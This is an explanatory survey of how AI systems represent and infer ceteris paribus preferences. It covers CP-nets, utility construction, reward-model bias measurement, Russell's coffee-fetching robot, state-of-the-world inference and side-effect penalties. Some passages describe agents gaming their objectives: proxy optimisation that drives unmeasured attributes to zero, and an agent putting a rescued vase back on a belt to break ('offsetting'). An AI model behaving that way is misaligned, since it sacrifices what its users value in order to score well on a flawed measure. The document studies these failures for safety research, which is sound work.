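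Statements without units are harder to interpret. In another of McGeachie's examples, someone repainting a house says that colour is five times as important as price. He takes this to mean that utility rises five times as fast with better colour as with better price. But these rates depend on the units. If the program records prices in cents instead of dollars, each unit of price matters a hundredth as much, and the same sentence expresses a different preference. Colour has no natural unit, so somebody has to choose a scale for it before "five times" has a definite meaning.

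### Utility functions that fit the statements

A program with a utility function can compare any two outcomes by calculating a number for each. In *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, McGeachie and Doyle (2002) show how to construct a utility function from a set of ceteris paribus statements. Their program draws an arrow from one outcome to another whenever a statement ranks the first above the second, then assigns numbers to the outcomes so that every arrow goes from a higher number to a lower one.

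Many different assignments of numbers to outcomes can agree with the same preference statements. One of McGeachie and Doyle's examples has seven outcomes. The statements rank m₁ above m₂, m₃ above m₄, and m₄ above both m₅ and m₆, and they don't include m₇. McGeachie and Doyle give four methods for assigning the numbers.

| Method | m₁ | m₃ | m₇ |
|---|---|---|---|
| length of the longest chain of worse outcomes below | 1 | 2 | 0 |
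| number of worse outcomes below | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| length of the longest chain in the graph, minus the longest chain above | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| position in one list that agrees with the statements | 7 | 5 | 1 |

All four functions agree with the statements. But m₃ is better than m₁ in the first two rows, equal to it in the third and worse in the fourth. The third method gives m₇ the highest score of any outcome, and the other three give it the lowest. McGeachie and Doyle say of unrelated outcomes that "we may order them as convenient".

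The graph can have 2ⁿ outcomes, so these methods take exponential time in the worst case. A program can save work by treating attributes separately, if the person's preferences allow it. Each attribute must at least be preferentially independent of the others, so that the ranking of its values never depends on theirs. A utility function is *additive* if it is a sum with one term for each attribute:

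u = u₁(price) + u₂(length) + u₃(airline)

Additivity requires more than the independence of each attribute. Suppose the traveller would choose a cheap, long flight over an expensive, short one with her favourite airline, but would choose the short one with any other airline because a long journey would be unbearable. These choices are consistent with all three of her goals, but no additive function fits her preferences. Such a function adds the same number to both flights' scores for a given airline, so changing the airline can't reverse their order.

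For gambles, additivity also means that only the chance of each value matters, not which values occur together. A coin toss between a cheap, short flight and an expensive, long one must be exactly as good as a coin toss between a cheap, long flight and an expensive, short one. But a traveller who wants above all to avoid an expensive, long flight would prefer the second coin toss.

McGeachie (2005), in *Recompiling Utility Functions in a Changing World*, describes a program that assumes independence until the statements contradict it. If someone prefers taking an umbrella in the rain and leaving it at home otherwise, the program puts the umbrella and the rain in one group. It then builds a function uᵢ for each group and adds them up:

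u = t₁u₁ + t₂u₂ + …

When the statements conflict within a group, the program sets some aside and looks for weights tᵢ that satisfy those. For instance, if the traveller says she would choose the cheap flight in the open pair, this becomes the condition t₁ > t₂ + t₃. When there is no conflict, any positive weights will do, and McGeachie suggests setting them all to 1. For the traveller's three original goals, the function then counts how many a flight meets. It therefore puts the expensive, short flight with her favourite airline above the flight that is only cheap, although her goals don't rank this pair.

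### Utilities for conditional preferences

An additive function can't represent a diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish. A *generalised additive* function can, because its terms may cover overlapping groups of attributes. For a dinner with a dessert, it could be

u = f₁(main course) + f₂(main course, wine) + f₃(dessert)

*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman 2013, first published in 2001) combines such functions with CP-nets. A *UCP-net* has one term for each attribute, which depends on that attribute and its parents. The sum of these terms must respect every ceteris paribus preference in the graph. Boutilier and colleagues prove that it does exactly when each parent *dominates* its children, meaning that the gain from improving the parent is at least as large as the total loss this can cause in the children's terms.

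Suppose meat is worth 5 points and fish 0, and a suitable wine is worth 1 point and an unsuitable one 0. Switching from fish to meat gains 5 points and loses at most 1, so the main course dominates the wine. If meat were worth only half a point, fish with white wine would beat meat with white wine, which contradicts the diner's unconditional preference for meat.

Now let ice cream be worth d points and cake 0. Any positive d agrees with the diner's preference for ice cream. For each of the six pairs of dinners that her CP-net leaves unranked, the table shows which dinner scores higher at three values of d.

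| With cake | With ice cream | d = 0.5 | d = 3 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meat, red | meat, white | cake | ice cream | ice cream |
| meat, red | fish, white | cake | cake | ice cream |
| meat, red | fish, red | cake | cake | ice cream |
| meat, white | fish, white | cake | cake | ice cream |
| meat, white | fish, red | cake | cake | ice cream |
| fish, white | fish, red | cake | ice cream | ice cream |

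All three functions satisfy everything the diner said. With the first, she would give up ice cream for a better wine, and with the last, she would accept fish with the wrong wine to get ice cream. She never stated either trade-off, so whoever chose d made that choice for her.

In return, the program can answer a dominance query by adding up two short lists of numbers, and the forward sweep still finds the best dinner. The program can also use the numbers to weigh risks, such as a one-in-three chance that the kitchen has run out of meat, which it couldn't do with a ranking alone.

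Like acyclic CP-nets, UCP-nets can't represent preferences over two attributes when the preference over each depends on the value of the other, unless the designer merges the two into one.

### Faster comparisons that add or lose rankings

Because dominance queries can take so long, several researchers have looked for faster substitutes for the order a CP-net implies. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2003), translate each preference into a *soft constraint*, a condition that an outcome may violate for a penalty. Their algorithm makes the penalty for violating a parent preference larger than the combined penalties its children can add. It then compares outcomes by their total penalties, in time proportional to the number of attributes.

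For the diner, the algorithm assigns a penalty of 2 to fish, 1 to an unsuitable wine and 1 to cake. Of the six unranked pairs, three become ties, and in the other three the dinner with cake ranks higher. For example, meat with red wine and cake has a penalty of 1, so it ties with meat with white wine and ice cream, which also has 1, and ranks above fish with white wine and ice cream, which has 2. The penalties come from the shape of the graph and the number of values each attribute has, so the result would be the same however strongly the diner preferred ice cream.

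Domshlak and colleagues also offer a second scheme that puts every unranked pair in a strict order. They consider ties more reasonable than an arbitrary strict order because the user can still choose between tied outcomes, though only if the program shows her both.

*Possibilistic logic* can avoid adding these ties. It represents each preference as a goal with a priority. The priorities can be symbols instead of numbers, with the sole requirement that a parent's priority is higher than its children's. Dubois, Prade and Touazi (2013), in *Conditional Preference Nets and Possibilistic Logic*, examine earlier claims that this reproduces CP-nets exactly, and find that the result depends on how one compares the violated goals.

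One method pairs off the violations of two outcomes and ranks the first outcome higher if it does at least as well in every pairing and better in at least one. The method never adds a ranking that the CP-net lacks, but it can miss some. For example, if a parent has two children, the CP-net ranks violating both children's preferences above violating the parent's. The method misses this ranking because it can't pair two small violations with one large one. Dubois and colleagues prove that the method gives exactly the CP-net's rankings when no attribute has more than one child. The diner's net meets this condition, so her six pairs stay unranked.

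The other method removes the violations that both outcomes share and compares the outcomes by the most serious ones that remain. It keeps every ranking in the CP-net but can add more. In the three-course example, it ranks the meal with the wrong soup and wine above the one with only the wrong main course, while the CP-net does not rank these two meals.

Dubois and colleagues think some of these gaps are a fault in CP-nets. In their example, one attribute is at the top of the graph, two are in the middle and two are at the bottom. The CP-net ranks an outcome with two violations at the bottom above an outcome with two in the middle, and ranks both above an outcome with a single violation at the top. They find it "troublesome" that the CP-net doesn't rank an outcome with one violation in the middle and one at the bottom against an outcome with two in the middle. Adding that ranking is plausible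 if attributes on the same level matter about equally. But the arrows of a CP-net imply an order of importance only between an attribute and its descendants, and a person may care more about an attribute at the bottom of one branch than about one in the middle of another.

### Recommending without fixing the weights

Boutilier and colleagues propose a way for a program to decide between options without inventing a trade-off. The program keeps every set of weights that fits the user's statements and chooses the option with the smallest *maximum regret*. For given weights, an option's regret is how much utility the user loses by getting it instead of the best option. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss over all the remaining sets of weights.

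Suppose a restaurant offers the diner two menus: meat with red wine and cake, worth 6 points, and fish with white wine and ice cream, worth 1 + d points, where d is known only to lie between 0 and 8. If the program recommends the meat, she loses at most 3 points compared with the fish, when d = 8. If it recommends the fish, she loses at most 5 points compared with the meat, when d = 0. The program therefore recommends the meat, and can report that she may lose up to 3 points by following the recommendation.

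The program can also ask a question before recommending anything. Here the only question needed is whether d is above or below 5, and either answer reduces the maximum regret to zero. With many menus, the program asks the question whose least helpful answer reduces the regret most. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that this may overlook questions that help only in combination.

While questions remain unanswered, the limits on the weights can change the recommendation. Boutilier and colleagues suggest starting with very loose limits, since users can easily supply them. But if the upper limit for d is 12 instead of 8, the maximum regret of the meat menu rises to 7 while that of the fish menu stays at 5, so the program recommends the fish. The diner's tastes are the same in both cases, so a program that has to act before she answers would choose her dinner based on a limit that nobody meant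 as a preference.

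## Inferring preferences from comparisons and instructions

All the methods so far need somebody to state the preferences as goals, tables, priorities or exchange rates. A program might instead infer them from what people choose, what they ask for and how they have arranged their surroundings. But the outcomes in such evidence rarely differ in only one attribute, so a program can seldom determine which difference a person was responding to.

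### Learning a CP-net from answers

The easiest evidence to interpret is a choice between two outcomes that differ in a single attribute, which researchers call a *swap*. Suppose the diner chooses red over white when both dinners have meat and ice cream, and white over red when both have fish and ice cream. Only the main course changed between the two questions, so her preference between the wines must depend on it.

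With ten yes-or-no attributes there are 5,120 swaps, but a program doesn't have to ask about all of them. Suppose each attribute has at most one parent. The program asks about one attribute twice, reversing the values of the other nine between questions. If the user's answer stays the same, the attribute has no parent, and if it changes, one of the nine is the parent. The program can find the parent by reversing half of the nine, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, which takes at most four more questions. That makes at most six questions per attribute, or 60 for the whole net.

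The shortcut fails if an attribute can have two parents. In an earlier example, someone prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white shirt if they aren't. Her preference doesn't change when the jacket and trousers both switch colours, so the program would infer that the shirt has no parents. To avoid this mistake, it has to query her preferences in enough contexts that every pair of attributes takes all four combinations of values.

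Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculate how many answers a program needs at the very least. They use the *VC dimension*, a standard measure in learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers fits some CP-net. For n yes-or-no attributes with at most k parents each, it is at least

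(n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1

which is also the largest number of table rows that such an acyclic net can have. An older theorem gives a minimum number of questions, which is the VC dimension times log₂(4/3), or about 0.415. For ten attributes, the results are as follows.

| Limit on parents | VC dimension | Questions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 19 | at least 8 |
| 2 | at least 35 | at least 15 |
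| no limit | 1,023 | at least 425 |

If the number of parents per variable is not limited, an answer about one context may give no information about any other, so learning a CP-net is hardly easier than asking about every row of its conditional preference tables.

These minimums hold even if the program can also show the user a complete net and ask her to point out a mistake in it. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the computer scientists Koriche and Zanuttini had proved that a program cannot learn acyclic nets efficiently from this kind of question alone. If the program can ask both kinds, the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes. Alanazi and colleagues prefer to use swaps alone, which are easier to put to real users, but they show that the number of questions then grows faster than logarithmically. They also adapt their method for nets with at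 most one parent per attribute to handle wrong or missing answers, under certain assumptions about how often these occur.

Choices outside an interview usually involve outcomes that differ in several attributes, which makes the choices much harder to learn from. Alanazi and colleagues report that Dimopoulos and others showed that checking whether an acyclic CP-net agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard, even with a fixed limit on the number of parents, and even when the two outcomes in each pair differ in at most two attributes. Dimopoulos and others concluded that a program cannot efficiently learn such nets from random comparisons of arbitrary outcomes, although it can from random swaps.

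Such comparisons can also mislead a program that has unlimited time. The diner's net does not rank meat with red wine and cake against fish with white wine and ice cream. Suppose a restaurant offers only these two menus, and she orders the meat. A program that looks for a net implying all her choices will wrongly infer that she sometimes prefers cake to ice cream, because a net can imply this choice only if some improving flip changes ice cream to cake. The program could instead require only that the net not contradict her choices, but then it would learn very little from this one.

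Swaps can't reveal a preference about an attribute that isn't on the program's list, such as the nuts in the diner's pistachio ice cream.

### What reward models learn from pairs of answers

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on comparisons of this mixed kind. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to select among its answers. Two answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone, layout and many other ways, and the people who compare them don't say which difference led to their choice.

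A small example shows how a preference for quality can become mixed with one for length. Suppose a reward model calculates

score = a × correct + b × long

where "correct" and "long" are 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If every chosen answer in the training data is correct and long, and every rejected one is wrong and short, the choices require only that a + b be positive. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 rewards only correctness. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 rewards only length, and fits the choices equally well. The two settings give opposite verdicts on a short correct answer and a long wrong one, but the training data has no such pair.

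The same mixture affects attempts to find out what a finished reward model responds to. The obvious test is to compare the average score of long answers with the average score of short ones. But if the long answers in the test set are also more helpful, the difference may be due to helpfulness, and a reward model that ignores length would seem to favour it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, a paper they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, try to measure the effect of one attribute alone. They define it as the *average treatment effect*, a term from the statistics of experiments:

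average of [score with the attribute − score without it]

where the two answers in each pair are identical in every other respect. In Wellman and Doyle's notation, this is the average of g(b), the amount that the attribute adds to an answer with residual b. Unlike a goal, which never makes an outcome worse, an attribute can have a positive average effect and still make some answers worse.

The average also depends on which cases the data set contains. Suppose wearing a raincoat is worth 5 points to someone on a wet day and −2 on a dry one. If 40 per cent of days are wet, the average effect is 0.8. If 20 per cent are wet, it is −0.6, although her preferences are the same. Reber and colleagues therefore also calculate separate averages for the answers that have the attribute and those that lack it. If she wears her raincoat exactly when it rains, the average is 5 for the days she wears it and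 −2 for the days she doesn't.

To get pairs of answers that differ in one attribute, Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite each answer with an instruction to change that attribute and nothing else. GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting spelling mistakes, regardless of the instruction. The researchers therefore had it rewrite each rewritten answer to change the attribute back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both texts in the comparison had correct spelling.

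They tested this on film reviews. The attribute was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that start with a vowel. A reward model gave one of these reviews the following scores.

| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | yes | no | yes |
| Spelling mistakes | many | none | none |
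| Score | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many mistakes Reber and colleagues added, while the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages moved further from zero with more mistakes.

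In another test, they replaced the reward model with a program that judges whether a review is positive, a judgment that should not depend much on length. They drew samples of 9,374 reviews in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. As the correlation grew, so did the effect of length estimated from simple averages. Estimates from single rewrites were close to zero but drifted downwards, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

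Reber and colleagues then examined several reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark. Simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewrites did. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such averages. The developers of one model had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length, from an earlier model. By the double-rewrite measure, the new model had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

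The conclusion about length is less secure than the result about vowels. Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives correct averages if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of everything else. Correcting spelling plausibly meets the first condition. Changing length may not, because lengthening an answer requires new content, whereas shortening it removes content. If GPT-4o lengthens answers with padding, the experiment measures how padding affects reward models' scores. The longer answers that people prefer may contain more information, and a reward model could score those higher without scoring padded answers higher.

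Length and content are linked attributes, like height and weight in Doyle and Wellman's example, and the wording of the rewrite instruction determines which changes count as part of the attribute. Reber and colleagues note that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" produce different rewrites and so test different attributes. They also acknowledge that judging whether a rewrite changed only the intended attribute is ultimately subjective. Their method therefore relies on a language model's interpretation of "change nothing else" instead of a written list of what to hold fixed, and somebody still has to check that interpretation.

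### Russell's reading of "fetch some coffee"

An instruction is also evidence of a preference. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour, including their requests. In his example, a woman called Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot to fetch coffee, but the station has none. A robot that treats the request as a goal travels 200 miles to the nearest town and returns ten days later with the dried remains of a cup of coffee. Harriet has had plenty of iced tea and Coca-Cola while waiting.

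Russell suggests that Harriet's request tells the robot that she prefers coffee to no coffee, all other things being equal. He cites Wellman and Doyle's 1991 paper and von Wright's 1972 paper for this idea. But the robot knows very little about her other preferences, so how can it do anything useful? Russell (2019), in the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, answers in three steps:

1. The instruction suggests that coffee is worth more to her than the robot would otherwise have expected, ceteris paribus.
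2. The robot's uncertainty about the value of other things doesn't matter as long as it leaves them unchanged.
3. Leaving them unchanged is usually good, because the world is roughly in the state that results when people act on their preferences for a long time.

The claim that coffee is worth more to Harriet than the robot expected is weaker than the claim that coffee is better for her than no coffee. If the robot knows that Harriet's doctor has forbidden her coffee, her request may only raise its estimate from very bad to slightly bad. The robot needs the stronger claim, which *Human Compatible* makes, before it has a reason to fetch coffee. The request also supports this claim only for circumstances like the present ones, since someone who asks for coffee at breakfast may not want any at midnight.

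Harriet may also be mistaken. As Russell notes, she may just need perking up and wrongly believe that the petrol station has coffee, in which case tea would do equally well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a related criticism of reward learning in general. Reward-learning methods usually assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often, and almost always when the difference in value is large. But people's choices also reflect their beliefs, biases and physical urges, which these methods don't separate from preferences. A robot that learned from Harriet's request in this way could mistake her false belief about what the station sold for a lasting preference for coffee over tea.

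**Why ignorance can be harmless.** In the notation for goals, let h(b) be the value of the situation without coffee and g(b) the amount that coffee adds. If the robot brings coffee and leaves the residual b as it was, the change in value is

[g(b) + h(b)] − h(b) = g(b)

The unknown h(b) cancels out, so the robot needs to know only that coffee is an improvement. If it also changes the residual from b to b′, the change in value is

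g(b′) + h(b′) − h(b)

and the robot has to know something about h.

This step is valid, but hardly any errand meets its condition. Russell points out that "adding coffee while subtracting money" may or may not be a good idea if the robot doesn't know how Harriet values the two. He fills this gap using the work of the philosopher H. Paul Grice, who studied how listeners infer more than a speaker's words literally mean. Harriet would not ask for coffee unless she thought it was available nearby at a price she would pay. The robot can therefore buy coffee at a reasonable price, but if a cup costs $22 or is 200 miles away, it should tell her instead.

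Grice's approach lets the robot estimate roughly how much Harriet values coffee relative to the usual drawbacks of fetching it. It helps less with something Harriet never thought about, such as a vase in the corridor. She presumably takes it for granted that the robot won't knock the vase over, but the robot can infer this only if it already knows that people care about vases.

Not knowing the value of something is no reason to preserve it. Suppose the robot thinks that knocking over an unfamiliar object is as likely to make Harriet 10 points better off as 10 points worse off. The expected change is zero, so if walking round the object delays the coffee and loses one point, a robot that maximises expected value will knock it over. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states that robots will generally be "minimally invasive" to avoid changing things of unknown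 value. That follows only if the robot has some reason to expect that changes usually make things worse. The claim that people have already shaped the world to suit themselves is meant to provide that reason.

### Preferences in the state of the world

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks readers to imagine an alien who visits Earth while all the humans are on holiday. The alien could infer from the carpets in their houses that people like soft, warm floors, and from the vases being in the middle of tables rather than at the edge that people don't want them to break.

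Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into an algorithm. In one example, a robot arrives in a room where Alice has been living, and she tells it to go to a purple door. She forgets to mention a vase that stands on the shortest route. The robot sees that the vase is intact, considers how Alice could have moved around the room earlier, and infers that she must have been avoiding the vase.

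The algorithm describes each state s by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward for a state is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ. For any θ, the algorithm assumes that she acted Boltzmann-rationally for T steps, and calculates how likely she was to end up in the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

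It then searches for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, taking into account which weights were plausible beforehand. Finally, it multiplies the task's weights by a number λ, which determines how much the task counts, and adds the result to θ.

A simplified calculation shows why an intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she has crossed the room three times, and that someone who didn't care about the vase would break it with probability 1/2 on each crossing. If Alice doesn't care, the vase survives all three crossings with probability 1/8. If she does, it is certain to survive. A robot that initially thought she was equally likely to care or not should, on seeing the vase intact, believe with probability 8/9 that she cares.

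Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with a method that follows only the stated reward, one that also penalises any change in the listed features, and one that also penalises actions that make states unreachable. The table shows which robots behaved as intended in small simulated grid worlds.

| Intended behaviour | Stated reward only | Penalty for changed features | Penalty for unreachable states | Inference from the state |
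|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid a vase on the route | no | yes | yes | yes |
| avoid a moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| harvest apples unasked | no | no | no | yes |
| supply the train with batteries unasked | no | no | no | yes |
| avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

The apple and battery examples show what inference can add to a rule against change. In the apple world, the stated reward is zero everywhere, but the basket holds two apples that weren't there when Alice started. The algorithm infers that she wants apples in the basket, and the robot picks more. Shah and colleagues doubt whether this is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

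Attributes also vary together in the battery world. Alice has put one of her two batteries into the train, so the robot finds a running train and one battery fewer. She may want the train to run or want to get rid of batteries, and the algorithm gives weight to both because the evidence hardly distinguishes them. The robot does what she wants here because using a battery also keeps the train running, but in a world with a rubbish bin the same weights could lead it to throw batteries away.

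In the last row of the table, the vase stands where Alice had no reason to walk. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so an observer who initially assigned probability 1/2 to her caring should still do so after seeing it intact. The algorithm gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase on its way to the door. Uncertainty about Alice's preferences did not make this robot minimally invasive. It avoided the vase only when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that would have required her to walk around the vase.

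The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it treats an intact vase as even stronger evidence that she cares about vases. It also treats two apples in a basket as evidence that she doesn't care much about apples, since she could have picked many more in a hundred steps.

The assumption that the world already suits people creates a bias towards the status quo. Shah and colleagues write that the inferred reward will very probably rate the robot's starting state as the best one, so a robot that followed it alone would often do nothing. The stated task usually requires some change, and λ determines how much weight it gets relative to the inferred reward. They tuned λ in their experiments, but outside a simulation somebody has to choose it without knowing Alice's true reward. They suggest that the robot adopt only the conditions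 Alice maintains whatever she is doing, such as keeping vases intact, and not her own tasks, such as going to a black door. One way to separate the two is to observe several people with different tasks and look for what they all preserve.

Even then, the state of the world shows what people have done, which is not always what they want. Shah and colleagues' robot knows what each of Alice's actions would have led to, so it can tell in principle whether she was unwilling or unable to change something. A household robot would often lack this knowledge. If its model leaves out the cost of repairs, it will infer from a leaking roof that the owner doesn't mind the leak. Russell's argument also refers to people in general, but some people have more influence on the world than others. Steps at the entrance to a building suit the people who built it, and a robot that inferred everyone's preferences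 from them would get a wheelchair user's wrong.

Conversely, people value some things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do, so their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. They think this limitation matters little for household robots but could be important for more capable systems.

The algorithm also can't learn that something matters if it isn't among the features, which Shah and colleagues wrote by hand. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a robot that learns how much Harriet cares about each item on a long list of climate concerns, including sea level, temperature and rainfall. The list omits the colour of the sky, so the robot will turn the sky orange if that slightly improves the results on the listed items. Russell's remedy is to allow for an unlimited number of unknown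 attributes, so that the robot looks for another when the known ones can't explain Harriet's choices. In 2019, he knew of no working example of this.

A robot can also ask Alice what she prefers. Shah and colleagues suggest that it could tell her about conflicts between her instruction and the reward it has inferred, and let her settle them. In Russell's theory, a robot asks when it is uncertain enough to justify taking up her time. The clearest question would vary only one thing. For example, would Alice mind a broken vase if the robot reached the door at the same time either way? To ask this, the robot must have noticed that its route would break the vase and have some reason to think she might care.

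## Making an agent leave the rest unchanged

On the preservation reading of a goal, an agent should bring about X and keep other things as they are. An agent that pursues only X often has a reason to change those other things, because it can use them as resources.

### What happens to attributes the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this problem with a mathematical model. Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers give the system a simplified utility function, or *proxy*, that covers only revenue and engagement. The model makes these assumptions:

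1. The designers' true utility is continuous and rises with each attribute when the others stay the same. Having more of any attribute is therefore always a ceteris paribus goal.
2. Resources are limited, so not every combination of values is possible. The cost of a state also rises with each attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.
3. The proxy rises with each attribute that it covers and ignores at least one other.
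4. The agent eventually raises the proxy as far as it can.

If the process settles in one state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the agent could raise the proxy further by slightly reducing an ignored attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy covers.

In the example, true utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5, for a utility of 20, and none can fall below 0. The system raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to 0, so utility falls to about 14.1.

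A second theorem gives conditions under which utility falls below any level u, however low. The possible states with utility of at least u must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. Diminishing returns from each attribute can ensure this. Some ignored attribute must also have a low enough minimum.

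In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these conditions are too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose utility is happiness plus beauty, neither can be negative, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty cannot exceed 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds here, but beauty cannot fall far enough to guarantee a loss. The conditions also exclude every utility function with a lower limit, although an agent can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

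Listing every attribute doesn't remove the danger either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose utility rises with every attribute that people care about, but which trade the attributes off differently than people do. Such an agent shares all of people's ceteris paribus goals. In one example, an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Its budget allows many cheap meals or fewer good ones.

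Cross and colleagues prove a theorem about combinations in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Suppose people value one of these combinations at η or less, and the set of possible combinations is bounded. Then some utility function that rises with every attribute will lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to outcomes that people value at η or less. The restaurant agent, for instance, might give up customer satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The theorem shows that such utility functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

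Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy with missing attributes still works if the designers calculate it from their true utility, with the missing attributes fixed at their starting values, and the agent keeps them there. The proxy then equals true utility, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other. The same cancellation made the robot's ignorance harmless when it fetched Harriet's coffee. If the designers can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, always including the attributes on which resources currently do the most and the least good, the process converges on the best possible state, given some further assumptions about the shape of the utility and cost functions.

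However, the agent has to leave unchanged even attributes that nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this set of attributes to be large and unknown, so they think the remedy is hard to implement.

### A penalty for change

One way to give an agent a general reason to leave things alone is to subtract a penalty for change from its reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for each step as

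r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. A designer who uses this formula has to settle four things:

- which attributes of the world d takes into account;
- which state to use as the baseline;
- how much each difference counts, compared with other differences and with the task;
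- which changes belong to the task.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the last of these with two tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but only the eggs have to be broken to complete the task. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid making the omelette, however much someone wanted it.

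Suppose that d is 1 for a broken vase and 1 for broken eggs, that the agent loses 2 points for the time it takes to walk round the vase, and that it gets 50 points for an omelette. If β is between 2 and 50, the agent walks round the vase and makes the omelette. If β is below 2, it breaks the vase, and if β is above 50, it doesn't make the omelette.

The formula does not mark the eggs as part of the task. The agent behaves well only because it gains more by breaking the eggs than by breaking the vase. If the detour round the vase lost the agent 60 points instead of 2, no single value of β would both protect the vase and allow the omelette. The weight β sets an exchange rate between the task and everything else, and a ceteris paribus goal does not provide one.

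### Three baselines for a vase on a conveyor belt

To compare baselines, Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt in a simulated grid world. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off.

**The starting state.** The vase is whole at the start, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt. That is the intended result in this test, but an agent with a different task would have the same reason, whether or not anyone wanted the vase moved. In a second test, the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that tries to preserve the starting state may take the plate away before it reaches the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

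**No action since the start.** This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase would have broken, so rescuing it counts as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses 3 points for each step on which the vase is whole when it would otherwise have been broken, and there are 15 such steps. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone earns 50 − 45 = 5 points. It can earn almost 50 by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

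*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent may incur a penalty when it takes the vase off the belt, but it receives its reward at the same time. From then on, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty.

| Baseline | The vase in the baseline, some time after the rescue | What the agent has a reason to do |
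|---|---|---|
| starting state | whole | keep the vase whole |
| no action since the start | broken | put the vase back on the belt |
| no action at this step | whole and off the belt | leave the vase alone |

The third baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the moving belt, and the vase breaks a few steps later. The agent incurs no penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase down, because the vase is still whole. It also incurs none when the vase breaks, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. To correct this, the agent simulates two futures whenever it considers an action. One starts after the action and the other after doing nothing, and in both the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the first, so putting it on the belt counts as a change.

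Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

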